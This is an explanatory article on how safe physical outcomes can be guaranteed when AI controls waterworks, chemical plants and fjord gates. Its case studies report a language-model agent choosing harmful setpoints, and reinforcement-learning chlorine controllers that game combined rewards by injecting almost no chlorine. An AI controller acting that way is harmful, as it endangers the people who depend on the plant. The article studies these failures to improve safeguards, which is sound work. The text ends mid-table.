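# Guaranteeing safe outcomes when AI controls physical processes

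## Background: AI controllers and what a guarantee about a physical outcome says

Industrial control systems run waterworks, chemical plants, cooling systems and power stations by measuring a physical process and adjusting pumps, valves and heaters in response. For most of the field's history, engineers wrote the rules for these adjustments by hand. An AI controller is a learned or AI-based component that takes over part of this work by choosing target values or direct commands for the machinery. The people who depend on a plant care about physical outcomes, such as whether the water is disinfected or a compressor still runs. Justifying a claim about such an outcome takes more than evidence about the software, because the outcome also depends on sensors, valves, weather and everything else between a command and its effect.

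### The control loop

NIST, the US standards institute, describes the basic control loop in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller, which compares it with a target, called the setpoint, and computes a command. An actuator, such as a control valve or a motor, carries out the command on the process. Control engineers call the process the plant, and the term here includes its pumps, valves, tanks and sensors. A disturbance is any influence on the plant other than the controller's commands, such as muddier river water, a hot day or a leak.

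In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated an acetone plant with a reactor and a distillation column. When they warmed the cooling water by 3 K, the pressure controller opened the cooling valve from about 60% to 69%, and the column pressure strayed by at most 0.011 bar before it returned to its setpoint. This is an ordinary control loop, and its controller contains no AI. The controller's output is a base value plus two corrections, one proportional to the present error and one that accumulates for as long as the error lasts.

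Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the loop in three equations:

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), \qquad y_k = h(x_k, v_k), \qquad u_k = \pi(y_k, r_k)$$

Here $k$ counts time steps and $x_k$ is the true state of the plant (levels, temperatures, concentrations). The command is $u_k$, the disturbance is $w_k$, the measurement is $y_k$ with noise $v_k$, and the setpoint is $r_k$. The controller is the function $\pi$, which takes as input the measurement, and this may differ from the true state. Limits on the plant take the form $g(x_k, u_k) \le 0$. The system uses AI when a learned function replaces $\pi$, replaces the model of $f$ from which engineers derive $\pi$, or picks $r_k$.

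### The layers of a plant

A large plant has many such loops, which engineers arrange in layers. At the top, real-time optimisation uses a model of the plant to search for the cheapest operating point within its limits and passes the result down as setpoints, as *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Below it there is often a supervisory controller, usually one that uses model predictive control (MPC). MPC uses a model to predict the plant's behaviour some way ahead, picks the sequence of commands that best meets its objective within the limits, applies the first command and then repeats the calculation. At the bottom, a regulatory layer of fast conventional loops carries out these decisions within seconds, according to *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023). The layers interfere with one another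 unless they run at different speeds. *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures* (2024) gives the rule of thumb that lower loops should respond at least five times faster than the loops above them.

Alarms and protective systems operate alongside this hierarchy. Vyas and Mercangöz's plant has eight regulatory loops, 22 alarms and 11 safety instrumented functions, which are independent chains of sensor, logic and actuator that bring the plant to a safe state. Commands pass through these parts in a fixed order. The regulatory layer issues a command, the supervisor may alter it, the protective logic may override both, and the equipment then responds as far as its condition allows. For example, the protective logic can command a vent valve to open fully, but a damaged valve may open only a fifth of the way.

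A sensible setpoint therefore does not guarantee a sensible outcome. The lower-level control loops may fail to reach it because of disturbances, measurement noise or actuator limits, which is the problem that motivates *ARRTOC* (2023). Restricting setpoints to a permitted range is not enough either, because the plant can go outside its limits while moving from one permitted setpoint to another.

### Kinds of AI controller

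Reinforcement learning uses trial and reward, mostly in a simulator, to produce a policy, which is a function from measurements to commands. It needs little prior knowledge of the plant. In their comparison of methods, Schoellig and colleagues list the guarantee for model-free reinforcement learning as "none intrinsic", so any assurance has to come from something engineers add.

Another approach is to train a neural network to imitate an MPC, which can be slow because it solves an optimisation problem at every step. Engineers record many plant states along with the MPC's command for each, and train the network to reproduce those commands. The network is fast but only approximates the MPC, so it may violate limits that the MPC satisfies. To prevent this, designers add safety margins large enough to cover the approximation error, or move any command that falls outside the permitted set back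 into it.

Learning can also supply the model inside an MPC without changing the optimiser. For instance, a Gaussian process predicts the plant's next state with an uncertainty band, and the optimiser stays further from the limits when the band is wider. This usually gives a probabilistic guarantee, which depends on the band being accurate. A related method, Bayesian regression on a fixed set of functions, produces too narrow a band if the functions do not suit the plant.

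Language models are the newest AI controllers. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, places predictive machine learning in the operational layers and language models typically in the business networks above them. It advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Researchers have since moved them closer to the machinery. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) let a language model propose purity setpoints for a simulated column every five minutes, above an unchanged regulatory layer. The model never commands an actuator directly, but the actuators still follow its setpoints.

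### What a product-level guarantee claims

A product-level guarantee is a justified claim about the delivered outcome or the equipment itself. For example, a waterworks might guarantee that the water entering the mains always contains at least the required concentration of disinfectant. This claim does not mention the AI controller, so it means the same thing whether a neural network or relays set the dose. However, the type of controller greatly affects how anyone could justify the claim.

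A developer can easily offer a weaker guarantee in place of one about the physical outcome. For example, a waterworks might check cryptographically that every command to the dosing pump came from the authorised controller. This check detects forged commands, but it lets through a genuine command to dose too little.

Monitoring a hazard also doesn't guarantee a safe outcome. NIST explains that in a typical monitoring system, the sensors are not directly connected to any actuator, and a person reads the values and decides what to do. A sensor may show that a server room is overheating, but the room cools only if somebody starts the auxiliary air conditioning and the unit works.

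A component can also perform well on average in one task and badly in another. Rosenthal compared the accumulated error of the language model with that of a conventional linear MPC. The language model's error was roughly a third of the MPC's when the task was to bring the column to a new operating point away from the design conditions, but about ten times the MPC's when the task was to hold the column steady against disturbances. A good average on the first task is therefore no evidence of how the language model will perform when the feed changes.

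### Failure without an attacker, and alarms without a remedy

Several of the risks that CISA lists for AI in industrial plants involve no attacker: poor sensor data in training, models that lose accuracy as production changes, and plain unreliability. In one scenario that Vyas and Mercangöz report, the reflux drum, a vessel that collects condensed liquid from the top of the column, began to leak at minute 10. A language-model agent, with no check on the merit of its commands, lowered the drum's level setpoint. The level loop responded normally by drawing out more liquid, and the drum reached its low-level trip at about minute 23. Without the agent, the same leak stopped the plant at about minute 46. Every command was genuine and the regulatory loop worked correctly, but the target was wrong. Rosenthal's experiments, which also involved no attackers, produced 318 proposals that Rosenthal counts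 as actively harmful and that a separate check had to correct.

Water can become unsafe in the same way. If a flood brings organic matter into a river, chlorine is used up faster. A dosing controller that learned from years of clear river water might then keep ordering a dose that is no longer enough. An intrusion detector would not catch this, because nobody has tampered with the controller or its messages.

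Even a correct, early alarm can sound when no remedy is left. In a diagnostic test on the acetone plant, the monitoring software confirmed a loss of condenser cooling within 1.5 minutes. In the matching fault scenario, the plant tripped about 13 minutes after the fault if nobody intervened, so there was time to act. Vyas and Mercangöz searched offline through the supervisor's options, including standby pumps, lower throughput, emergency cooling and new temperature setpoints. In all four scenarios with this fault, no single permitted action in the search kept the plant's predicted course within its limits. The search did not cover combinations of actions, which might have worked.

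Schoellig and colleagues make the general point that a plant can satisfy every limit now and already be in a state from which a later violation is unavoidable. A tank is in such a state if its level is still acceptable but the inlet valve has jammed and water is flowing in faster than the outlet can ever drain it. An alarm helps only if it sounds while a sufficient response is still possible, and somebody has to work out in advance when that is. For drinking water, test results can come too late for any response to prevent exposure. Shetty, reporting for SciDev.Net on earlier World Health Organization guidelines, noted that tests of water samples often identify pollutants long after people have drunk the water. The organisation therefore emphasised protecting sources and controlling treatment.

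### Abstract and operational guarantees

Engineers can sometimes prove that a controller keeps a plant within its limits. What they prove concerns a mathematical model of the plant. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, a survey of 104 papers on computer-controlled physical systems, give the step from model to plant a precise form. They distinguish four things: the real system $w$, the environment $e$ in which it runs, the model $m$, and the design-time material $x$, such as training data and calibration logs. (In their notation $w$ and $x$ have nothing to do with the disturbance and state above.)

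An abstract guarantee $\hat{G}$ is a property of the pair $(m, x)$. A proof or a computation can establish it without reference to any particular plant. An operational guarantee $G$ is a falsifiable statement about the pair $(w, e)$, the real system in its real surroundings. An assumption $A$ is a condition on the whole configuration $u = (w, e, m, x)$, and it must be possible both for it to hold and for it to fail. The three fit together in one implication:

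$$(m, x \models \hat{G}) \;\land\; (u \models A) \;\Rightarrow\; (w, e \models G)$$

If the model has the property and the assumptions hold, the real system has it.

In the waterworks, $m$ might be a set of equations for chlorine decay in a contact tank, and $x$ the measurements engineers used to fit the decay rate. The real system $w$ is the tank with its ageing sensor, and the environment $e$ is the river this week. The assumptions would include a maximum sensor error, a maximum decay rate and a pump that delivers the commanded dose. An engineer can test each of these. Li and colleagues' survey excluded statements such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably", because no observation could show them to be false. They give the absence of distribution shift as an example of a proper assumption, meaning that data from the running plant follow the same statistical distribution as the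 design data.

When an assumption fails, the proof remains correct but no longer supports any conclusion about the tank. The water may still be safe.

Experiments in simulation can hide this step because the experimenter makes the assumptions true. In one arrangement, Vyas and Mercangöz tested each proposed command on a digital twin, a simulation of the particular plant, before applying it. The twin was an exact copy of the simulated plant, and they paused the plant while the software computed its answer. At a real site, engineers would have to show that the twin is accurate enough and that the software responds in time. Decisions with the twin took about two to seven minutes on average, depending on the language model, out of the 13 minutes available after the loss of cooling.

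### What "at all times" demands

Claims about limits vary in strength, and Schoellig and colleagues treat worst-case, probabilistic and average versions separately. In the table, $\mathcal{W}$ is the set of disturbances the designer allows for, $N$ is a number of time steps, $\delta$ is a small probability, $c$ is the penalty for each violation, and $d$ is the total penalty allowed.

| Claim | Typical formal statement | What it still permits |
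|---|---|---|
| Always | $g(x_k,u_k) \le 0$ for every $k$ and all disturbances in $\mathcal{W}$ | Violations when a disturbance falls outside $\mathcal{W}$ |
| With high probability | $\Pr[g(x_k,u_k) \le 0 \text{ for all } k \le N] \ge 1-\delta$ | Violations in a fraction $\delta$ of periods of length $N$ |
| On average | $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k c(x_k,u_k)\right] \le d$ | Any single violation, if the expected total stays within budget |

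A guarantee about an average is suitable for energy bills but unsuitable for drinking water. If water gets no chlorine for an hour and double the dose for the next hour, the average dose is correct, but the extra chlorine doesn't help the people who already drank the untreated water.

A guarantee that gives a probability should also state the period it covers. Suppose a controller makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, and stays within the limit with probability 99.9% at each one. If errors are independent, it gets through a day without a violation with probability $0.999^{288} \approx 0.75$, so there is about a one in four chance of a violation each day. Even at one failure per million decisions, the chance of at least one in a year is about 10%. Real errors tend to cluster, because a model that is wrong at one decision is probably still wrong at the next. Violations therefore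 occur on fewer days than the calculation suggests, but continue for longer when they do occur.

A claim of "always" rules out this kind of accounting. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS* (2018), argue that a safety analysis cannot ignore a disturbance because it has a probability of only 5%, since it may still occur during a long drive. A waterworks runs for decades. Their example is a car that must stop before an obstacle. With speed $v$, braking deceleration $B$ and a disturbance that can push the car forward by at most $d_{\max}$, the distance to the obstacle must always exceed

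$$\frac{v^2}{2(B - d_{\max})}$$

A car travelling at 20 m/s with brakes that slow it at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop if there is no disturbance, and 50 m if a disturbance can reduce the braking by up to 1 m/s². The controller must keep the larger distance on every trip, including the many with no disturbance. If it does, the states that satisfy the condition form an invariant set, which the controlled system never leaves once it is inside. A guarantee that the system stays within its limits at all times requires an invariant set that lies entirely within those limits.

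The price can be too high. Schoellig and colleagues note that strict satisfaction of limits is sometimes infeasible or excessively cautious, and many designs accept small temporary violations for that reason. There is a deeper difficulty as well, since nobody can be certain that a real disturbance will stay below $d_{\max}$. Chance comes back in through the assumptions. The implication of Li and colleagues shows how much of it comes back: if the proof about the model is sound, the outcome can fail only when some assumption fails, and so

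$$\Pr[\text{outcome fails}] \le \Pr[\text{some assumption fails}]$$

If engineers can show that sensor errors, decay rates and pump faults all stay within their assumed bounds in 999 years out of 1,000, then the water falls below its limit in at most one year out of 1,000. The proof cannot improve on that figure, and engineers have to get the evidence for it from the plant.

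## Writing the outcome as a limit, and why a training penalty does not enforce it

Guaranteeing an outcome requires a condition that someone can check. No instrument directly measures whether water is disinfected, so engineers set limits on quantities they can measure or calculate, such as chlorine concentration, flow and water level. The plant states that meet all the limits make up the safe set. If the engineers choose the wrong limits, the outcome can still be bad even when the controller keeps the plant inside the safe set.

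### From an outcome to a safe set

Ringkøbing Fjord, on the Danish west coast, is a basin of 290 km² behind a dam with 14 gates to the North Sea. Human operators open and close the gates. Starting from the Danish Coastal Authority's informal specification, Kristjansen, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control*, wrote down three safety requirements:

- The fjord's level must stay between 0 and 0.25 m above the national reference height. Higher water floods homes, and lower water dries out nesting sites.
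- Operators may let seawater in only when the wind exceeds 8 m/s, although one gate may stay open for fish.
- The gates must stay closed when the levels on their two sides differ by more than 1 m, because the force could damage them permanently.

The level limit restricts something that residents and wildlife experience directly. The wind limit is a proxy for salinity, since wind mixes the incoming seawater with the fresh water. Salinity data arrive only once a week, too rarely for a controller that acts every ten minutes. If wind is a poor guide to mixing, the wildlife can suffer even if the controller meets every written limit. The 1 m limit protects the gates and is not directly related to the water level.

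### A tank with two kinds of limit

In a hypothetical waterworks, chlorinated water sits in a storage tank at the outlet to give the chlorine time to disinfect it, and then a pump sends the water to the town.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Floor area | 100 m² |
| Inflow $u$, which the AI controller chooses every 60 s | 0 to 0.08 m³/s |
| Demand $q$, which the town determines | 0 to 0.05 m³/s |
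| Level at which the tank overflows | 4 m |
| Level below which the pump suffers damage | 1 m |
| Chlorine concentration $C$ | 0.8 mg/L |
| Baffling factor | 0.5 |
| Required concentration times contact time | 30 mg·min/L (illustrative) |

If $h_k$ is the level in metres at step $k$, then

$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{60}{100}\,(u_k - q_k)$$

A single command can raise the level by at most 4.8 cm, when nobody draws water, and the level can fall by at most 3 cm in a step, when the inflow is zero and demand is at its peak. The equipment is safe as long as $1 \le h \le 4$.

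The water needs a separate calculation. Chlorine takes time to kill microbes, so waterworks multiply its concentration by the contact time and call the product CT. Dividing the tank's volume by the flow gives the average time that water spends inside, but some of it takes a short cut from inlet to outlet. The baffling factor corrects for this. It is the fraction of the average time after which the fastest tenth of the water has left, and engineers credit the tank with only that shorter time. At peak demand this gives

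$$CT = 0.8 \times 0.5 \times \frac{100\,h}{0.05 \times 60} \approx 13.3\,h \ \text{mg·min/L}$$

At 1 m the pump is safe, but CT is only 13.3 mg·min/L, less than half of the required 30. To reach 30, the tank must hold 2.25 m. If the inflow stops at peak demand, the level takes about 42 minutes to fall from 2.25 m to 1 m. The town receives under-treated water throughout that time, and a protective trip set at 1 m does not activate until the level gets there. Limits that protect the equipment therefore do not necessarily protect the product.

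The converse fails too. For a demand $q$ in m³/s, the water needs a level of at least $45q$ metres. At 0.02 m³/s that is 0.9 m, which would satisfy the CT requirement and damage the pump. A limit that follows demand would be $h \ge \max(1, 45q)$. Fixing the lower limit at 2.25 m is simpler, because it holds for any demand the town can make and needs no flow meter. The price is storage, since the usable volume drops from 300 m³ to 175 m³. With the fixed limit, the safe set is

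$$S = \{h : 2.25 \le h \le 4\}$$

This set depends on the chlorine concentration. At peak demand the requirement is $C \times h \ge 1.8$. If a flood brings in organic matter that uses up chlorine and $C$ falls to 0.5 mg/L, the tank needs 3.6 m of water. At 0.4 mg/L it would need 4.5 m, which is above the overflow, so no inflow command could make the water safe.

The set also depends on how water moves through the tank. *How Effective is Model Predictive Control in Real-Time Water Quality Regulation?* (Wang, Taha and Abokifa, 2020) models storage tanks as completely and instantly mixed, as does the standard simulator EPANET. In a perfectly mixed tank, a tenth of the water leaves within about 0.105 of the average residence time. With a baffling factor of 0.105 instead of 0.5, the required level exceeds 10 m. A factor of 0.5 is realistic only if internal walls guide the water, so somebody has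 to check that the walls are there and intact.

### Legal limits on disinfected water

US law uses the same product of concentration and time. Waterworks that draw on rivers or lakes and do not filter the water must determine both quantities every day at peak hourly flow, according to the federal monitoring rules in eCFR, the government's online text of its regulations. They divide the result by a value from a table, and the ratio must be at least 1. The table gives the CT that inactivates 99.9% of the cysts of *Giardia*, an intestinal parasite. For a chlorine concentration of 0.8 mg/L, some of its values in mg·min/L are:

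| Water temperature | pH 6 or lower | pH 7 | pH 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 26 | 37 | 53 |
| 10 °C | 78 | 110 | 158 |
| 0.5 °C or lower | 145 | 205 | 295 |

The tank's illustrative 30 mg·min/L would be enough only in warm, acidic water. Even a full tank reaches 53.3 mg·min/L at peak demand, so in winter the works would need far more contact time elsewhere. Works that filter need less disinfection, because the law counts what the filters remove towards the same 99.9%. A level limit that engineers calculate in July is wrong by January, so a controller that keeps to it will still under-treat the water.

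The law also sets a minimum for the residual, the chlorine that remains in the water and stops microbes from recolonising the pipes. Wang and colleagues report that overdosing causes bad taste and smell and the excessive formation of by-products, compounds that form when chlorine reacts with other substances in the water. The Code of Federal Regulations (2009) accordingly sets separate maximum levels for by-products and for the disinfectant itself. According to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, however, a works may exceed the chlorine maximum for as long as public health requires. A programmer who enters that maximum as an absolute limit therefore makes the controller stricter than the law, which could prevent it from adding extra chlorine to protect people during a contamination event.

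### Limits that involve time

Many legal limits cannot be checked from the plant's state at one instant. Under the US rule in eCFR's *§ 141.72 Disinfection*, the residual in water entering the distribution system must not stay below 0.2 mg/L for more than four hours. Temporal logic is a notation that makes such requirements exact. Let $\Box\,\varphi$ mean that $\varphi$ holds at every time from now on, and let $\Diamond_{[0,a]}\,\varphi$ mean that $\varphi$ holds at some time within the next $a$ hours. The tank's limit and the residual rule then become

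$$\Box\,(2.25 \le h \le 4) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Box\,\Diamond_{[0,4]}\,(C \ge 0.2)$$

The residual formula requires every four-hour window to contain a moment with enough chlorine. Written this way, the rule has an obvious gap: the residual could recover for one minute every four hours and be too low the rest of the time. A stricter version might demand that each recovery last, say, 20 hours:

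$$\Box\,\big(C < 0.2 \;\rightarrow\; \Diamond_{[0,4]}\,\Box_{[0,20]}\,(C \ge 0.2)\big)$$

Here $\Box_{[0,20]}$ means "throughout the next 20 hours". Software can check formulas like these against a recorded or simulated run and calculate a margin, usually called robustness. For the tank, robustness is the smallest distance between the level and either limit during the run, and it is negative if the level ever went outside the limits.

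The same US rule also has weaker requirements than the four-hour limit. Unfiltered systems may miss the required inactivation on one day each month. In the pipes, a works breaks the rule only if the residual is undetectable in more than 5% of each month's samples for two months running. State rules also differ. Pennsylvania DEP's *State Disinfectant Residual Requirements* (2015) lists Alabama as requiring a public notice after four hours below 0.2 mg/L and bacterial tests after 24 hours.

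Compliance with such rules therefore does not guarantee that all the water delivered has enough chlorine. At peak demand, the tank could send out 720 m³ of water with too little chlorine in four hours without breaking the four-hour rule. For unfiltered systems, the law comes closer to a limit at every instant by requiring either backup dosing equipment or an automatic valve that stops delivery whenever the residual falls below 0.2 mg/L. A state can rule out the valve where cutting off the water would endanger health or firefighting.

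### Penalties and constrained reinforcement learning

Once the limit is exact, the controller has to respect it. The usual first attempt in reinforcement learning is to add a penalty for violations to the quantity that training minimises. For the fjord gates, Kristjansen and colleagues minimised the expected value of

$$10^6\,T_{\text{out}} + 0.1\,W + 20\,N_{\text{gate}} + T_{\text{fish}}$$

where $T_{\text{out}}$ is the number of minutes outside the permitted range, $W$ adds up the squared waiting times of boats, $N_{\text{gate}}$ counts changes to the gates, and $T_{\text{fish}}$ is the number of minutes in which fish could have passed but found the gates closed.

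A penalty of this kind discourages violations but does not rule them out. At a weight of $10^6$, one minute outside the range is penalized as much as 50,000 gate changes. The researchers also tried a weight of 10, at which two minutes outside the range are penalized as much as a single gate change. At that weight, a policy that leaves the range to avoid gate changes can be optimal. The penalty also depends only on duration, so a minute at 1 mm above the limit is penalized as much as a minute at 1 m above it.

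A large penalty should prevent violations that are certain or likely, provided some policy never breaks the limit and the penalty outweighs anything a violation could save. It does less against rare violations, because training minimises the expected total penalty. Even at a weight of $10^6$, a one-in-a-million chance of one minute outside the limit adds only 1 to that total, the same as closing the gates to fish for a minute. Training also finds only an approximately optimal policy, and a very large penalty makes this harder. Kristjansen and colleagues point out that it can obscure the difference between 30 and 60 gate changes.

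Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the hand-picked price with a budget. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, give the standard form, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,\ell(x_k,u_k)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,c(x_k,u_k)\right] \le d$$

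Here $\ell$ is the running cost, such as energy, $c$ is the cost of a violation, and $d$ is the budget. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later costs count for less. A common method adds $\lambda$ times the excess over the budget to the running cost and raises $\lambda$ while the policy exceeds the budget. The algorithm sets $\lambda$ automatically, but it does so by responding to violations that have already occurred in training.

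In the tank, suppose $c = 1$ for every minute below 2.25 m, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a budget of $d = 0.01$. Now take a policy that keeps the level high for 16 hours, then lets it drop below the limit and never refills the tank. Its discounted violation cost is

$$\sum_{k=960}^{\infty} 0.99^k = \frac{0.99^{960}}{0.01} \approx 0.0065$$

The policy is within budget, even though the town drinks under-treated water from the first evening on. A discount factor closer to 1 delays when this can happen but doesn't prevent it.

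The limit is more useful if it drops the discount and counts violations over a fixed period. If each minute in violation counts as 1, the probability of any violation in the period cannot exceed the expected number of violated minutes, which is at most $d$ when the policy meets the limit. A limit of 0.001 per year therefore implies at most a one in 1,000 chance of a violation in a year. It is hard to show that the trained policy meets so small a limit, because a finite number of simulated runs supports only limited confidence.

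Bloor and colleagues distinguish "statistical safety", which limits expected cost, from hard safety, which must hold at every time step. They conclude that process plants typically need hard safety, both during and after training.

Some of the methods in the survey move towards hard safety. Some train against a tighter limit than the real one, for example 2.4 m instead of 2.25 m, and adjust the gap until violations are rare enough. Another solves a small optimisation problem before each command so that the command satisfies known limits.

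A constraint that holds at every step may still be a limit on a running total. In *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) study a problem much like the tank, in which a learned controller schedules pumps to save energy and carbon while keeping a tank near its normal level. Their method guarantees, at every step and for every sequence of demands, that the accumulated risk stays within a chosen factor of the risk that a trusted conventional controller would have accumulated. Risk here grows with the distance from the normal level and with the power load. This guarantee is much stronger than one about averages. They also prove that a fixed blend of the learned and trusted commands cannot provide it for every learned policy unless the blend ignores the learned part. But if the trusted controller sometimes lets the tank run low,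 the learned one may do so too. And since the permitted excess grows with the accumulated risk, a long uneventful period can leave room for one large deviation.

### Chlorine control in simulation

In 2025 the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) hosted a contest to control chlorine injection in a simulated water network during wastewater contamination, using only sensor data (IJCAI, *Competitions and Challenges*, 2025). The controllers could inject chlorine at five points and received readings from 17 chlorine sensors and two flow sensors. The organisers tested them on a secret 365-day scenario with random contamination events and published the scores on the project page, WaterFutures' *1st AI for Drinking Water Chlorination Challenge @ IJCAI-2025*. Lower scores are better in every column.

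| Entry | Chlorine injected | Bound violations | Infection risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 31.0 million | 0.103 | 6.656 |
| Team 3 | 19.1 million | 0.150 | 8.067 |
| Team 5 | 0.21 million | 0.171 | 9.082 |
| Teams 2 and 4 | 0 | 0.171 | 9.085 |

Team 1 reduced the violation score by about 40% and the infection score by about 27%, compared with injecting nothing. Violations remained, however, and a single score for the whole network over a year does not show when or where they happened. The scores also do not isolate how much learning contributed, because the solutions at the contest ranged from hand-written rules to deep reinforcement learning.

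Two of the five controllers that the organisers tested injected no chlorine. They came joint first on the amount of chlorine used and on the smoothness of dosing, since they used none and their dose never changed. This can happen when a safety requirement is one score among several.

In a participant's report, *Leveraging Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription in Multi-Objective Chlorination Control Systems*, Monsia, Francon and colleagues (2025) combined the limits and a penalty for chlorine use into one reward that can favour the same behaviour. Under their formula, a network with no chlorine anywhere scores −10 per step, while one with every point inside the limits scores 5, minus 0.1 for each unit of chlorine injected. Full compliance therefore scores worse than no chlorine once the five stations together inject more than 150 units per step, and each station could inject up to 10,000.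 The final controllers' violation scores were between 0.173 and 0.175, which the team took as a sign of little or no learning.

In the follow-up study, *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution*, Monsia, Young and colleagues (2026) used the contest's network and limits of 0.2 to 0.4 mg/L. They had noticed that controllers tended to settle on almost no injection, so they weighted under-dosing five times as heavily as overdosing. They then trained one controller with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and another by evolving neural networks against a single combined reward. Both still settled on very small injections. They think the noisy combined reward probably caused this. The shape of the penalty may also have contributed, because a concentration cannot fall below zero. This caps the penalty for under-dosing at about 10 per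 step, while the penalty for overdosing can approach 50.

They had more success with an evolutionary method that kept four objectives separate and introduced them in stages. These are some of the results on a three-day scenario that the researchers had kept out of training:

| Controller | Bound violations | Infection risk |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.114 | 5.160 |
| Constant injection, 0.3 mg/L | 0.114 | 5.160 |
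| Evolved, objectives in stages | 0.463 | 3.627 |
| Constant injection, 250 mg/L | 0.840 | 3.612 |
| Random injection, 0 to 10,000 mg/L | 16.673 | 0.106 |

The collapsed PPO controller was no better than a small constant dose. It still had one of the lowest violation scores, partly because the water already contained 0.4 to 0.6 mg/L of chlorine when it entered the network. In this table, controllers with more bound violations had lower infection risk. Random overdosing almost eliminated infections, but only by far exceeding the chlorine limit. No controller in the study combined a low infection risk with few violations, and it is unclear whether any could have with the same five injection points.

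The concentration limits were therefore a poor stand-in for the outcome during contamination. The researchers did not train on infection risk, because contamination events are random and the risk cannot be calculated at each step. Introducing the same four objectives in a different order changed the infection score from 3.6 to 5.1. Even a perfect chlorine controller would leave some risk. Paraskevopoulos (2024), in *Modeling the health impact of wastewater contamination events*, found that large contaminations can still cause infections in chlorinated networks, in part because the parasite *Cryptosporidium* resists chlorine.

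### The fjord gates

The Danish study is the most favourable evidence for a penalty. Kristjansen and colleagues trained controllers on a digital twin of the fjord, using three-day periods from 2018 with normal, low and high sea levels. They compared these controllers with fixed rules based on the authority's internal guidelines.

| Sea levels | Rules: time in range | Rules: worst breach | Learned: time in range | Learned: smallest margin |
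|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 63.2% | 1 mm | 100% | 4.0 cm |
| Low | 82.0% | 2 mm | 100% | 3.5 cm |
| High | 76.9% | 2.0 cm | 100% | 6.0 cm |

The learned controllers always kept the water level within the range. Under the rules, it was outside the range more than a third of the time in the normal scenario, but by no more than a millimetre, because the rules drain the fjord right down to the lower limit. The percentages therefore exaggerate the difference. The rules' 2 cm breach in high water is more informative, since they don't use the weather forecast that the learned controllers were trained with. The learned controllers caused more wear, with about 40 gate changes instead of 26 in the normal scenario.

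These results cover nine days of simulated weather. For each period, the researchers trained three controllers, kept the best and tested it on the same period. The 100 test runs per scenario differed only in when boats arrived. The twin treats the fjord's surface as flat, but strong wind can make the water levels at its two ends differ by 70 cm, nearly three times the width of the permitted range. A 3.5 cm margin in the twin is therefore weak evidence about the water level at a particular house.

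In a further experiment, the researchers varied the weight of the penalty, training 50 controllers for each scenario at each of six weights from 10 to $10^6$. The worst controller was outside the range for about 0.55% of the time, or 24 minutes in three days, and only by millimetres. Almost all violations occurred at weights below 1,000. A high enough weight made violations rare in this model, but the researchers had to find that weight by experiment, and another fjord or cost function would need a new experiment.

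Kristjansen and colleagues instead built the wind and gate-force limits into their model. The command to open all the gates to the sea is unavailable when the wind is below 8 m/s, and the gates cannot open when the levels differ by more than 1 m. No choice of weights can therefore make a controller break these limits in the simulation.

The level limit is harder to build in, because whether a command is safe depends on how the sea level changes next. In the high-water scenario, the sea stays above the fjord's permitted range for more than 24 hours, so the gates have to stay closed while the rivers keep flowing in. At the average January inflow, this raises the fjord by about 2.6 cm a day. A fjord that starts such a period at 24 cm is within its 25 cm limit but will exceed it whatever the controller does. A rule that blocks unsafe commands would therefore have to act before the sea rises.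 The researchers plan to add such a rule, a shield that would remove any action that can lead to an unsafe state.

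## Independent protection layers that do not rely on the AI

Training alone cannot make a controller respect a limit, but the chemical and oil industries have never relied on any controller to do so. They assume that ordinary control will sometimes fail, and they install separate equipment to keep those failures from becoming accidents. For example, a relief valve opens at the same pressure whether a neural network or a human operator gave the bad command.

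### Relief devices, interlocks and trips

The simplest protection has no electronics. A spring holds a relief valve shut until the pressure in the vessel overcomes the spring, and an overflow pipe drains any water that reaches its opening. An interlock blocks an action unless a condition is met, for instance by cutting power to a pump's starter while the suction valve is closed. A safety instrumented function, or trip, uses its own sensor, logic and valve to bring the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a fixed threshold.

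Two international standards set out how to design trips. IEC 61508 covers electrical and programmable safety systems in general, and manufacturers of safety devices follow it. IEC 61511 adapts it for companies that build and run process plants. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009) reproduces the main part of the 2003 edition of IEC 61511. It starts from the principle that a process should be inherently safe wherever possible, with protective systems for the remaining risk. The method works for any liquid in a tank, though waterworks are not among the industries the standard names.

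In the waterworks' storage tank, a float switch at 3.9 m, 10 cm below the overflow, could close a separate valve on the inlet. The water can rise by at most 4.8 cm a minute, so the valve must close within about two minutes.

### How often a trip may fail

A trip can break without anyone noticing, because on an ordinary day it does nothing. Engineers look for hidden faults with periodic proof tests. Suppose such faults arise at a rate of $\lambda$ per year and the tests are $T$ years apart. Each fault then lasts $T/2$ years on average before a test finds it, so at a random moment the trip is out of action with a probability of about $\lambda T/2$. With one fault a century and yearly tests, this is 0.5%. Engineers call it the probability of failure on demand, where a demand is an occasion on which the trip has to act. IEC 61511 sorts trips into four safety integrity levels (SILs):

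| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which the trip reduces risk | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
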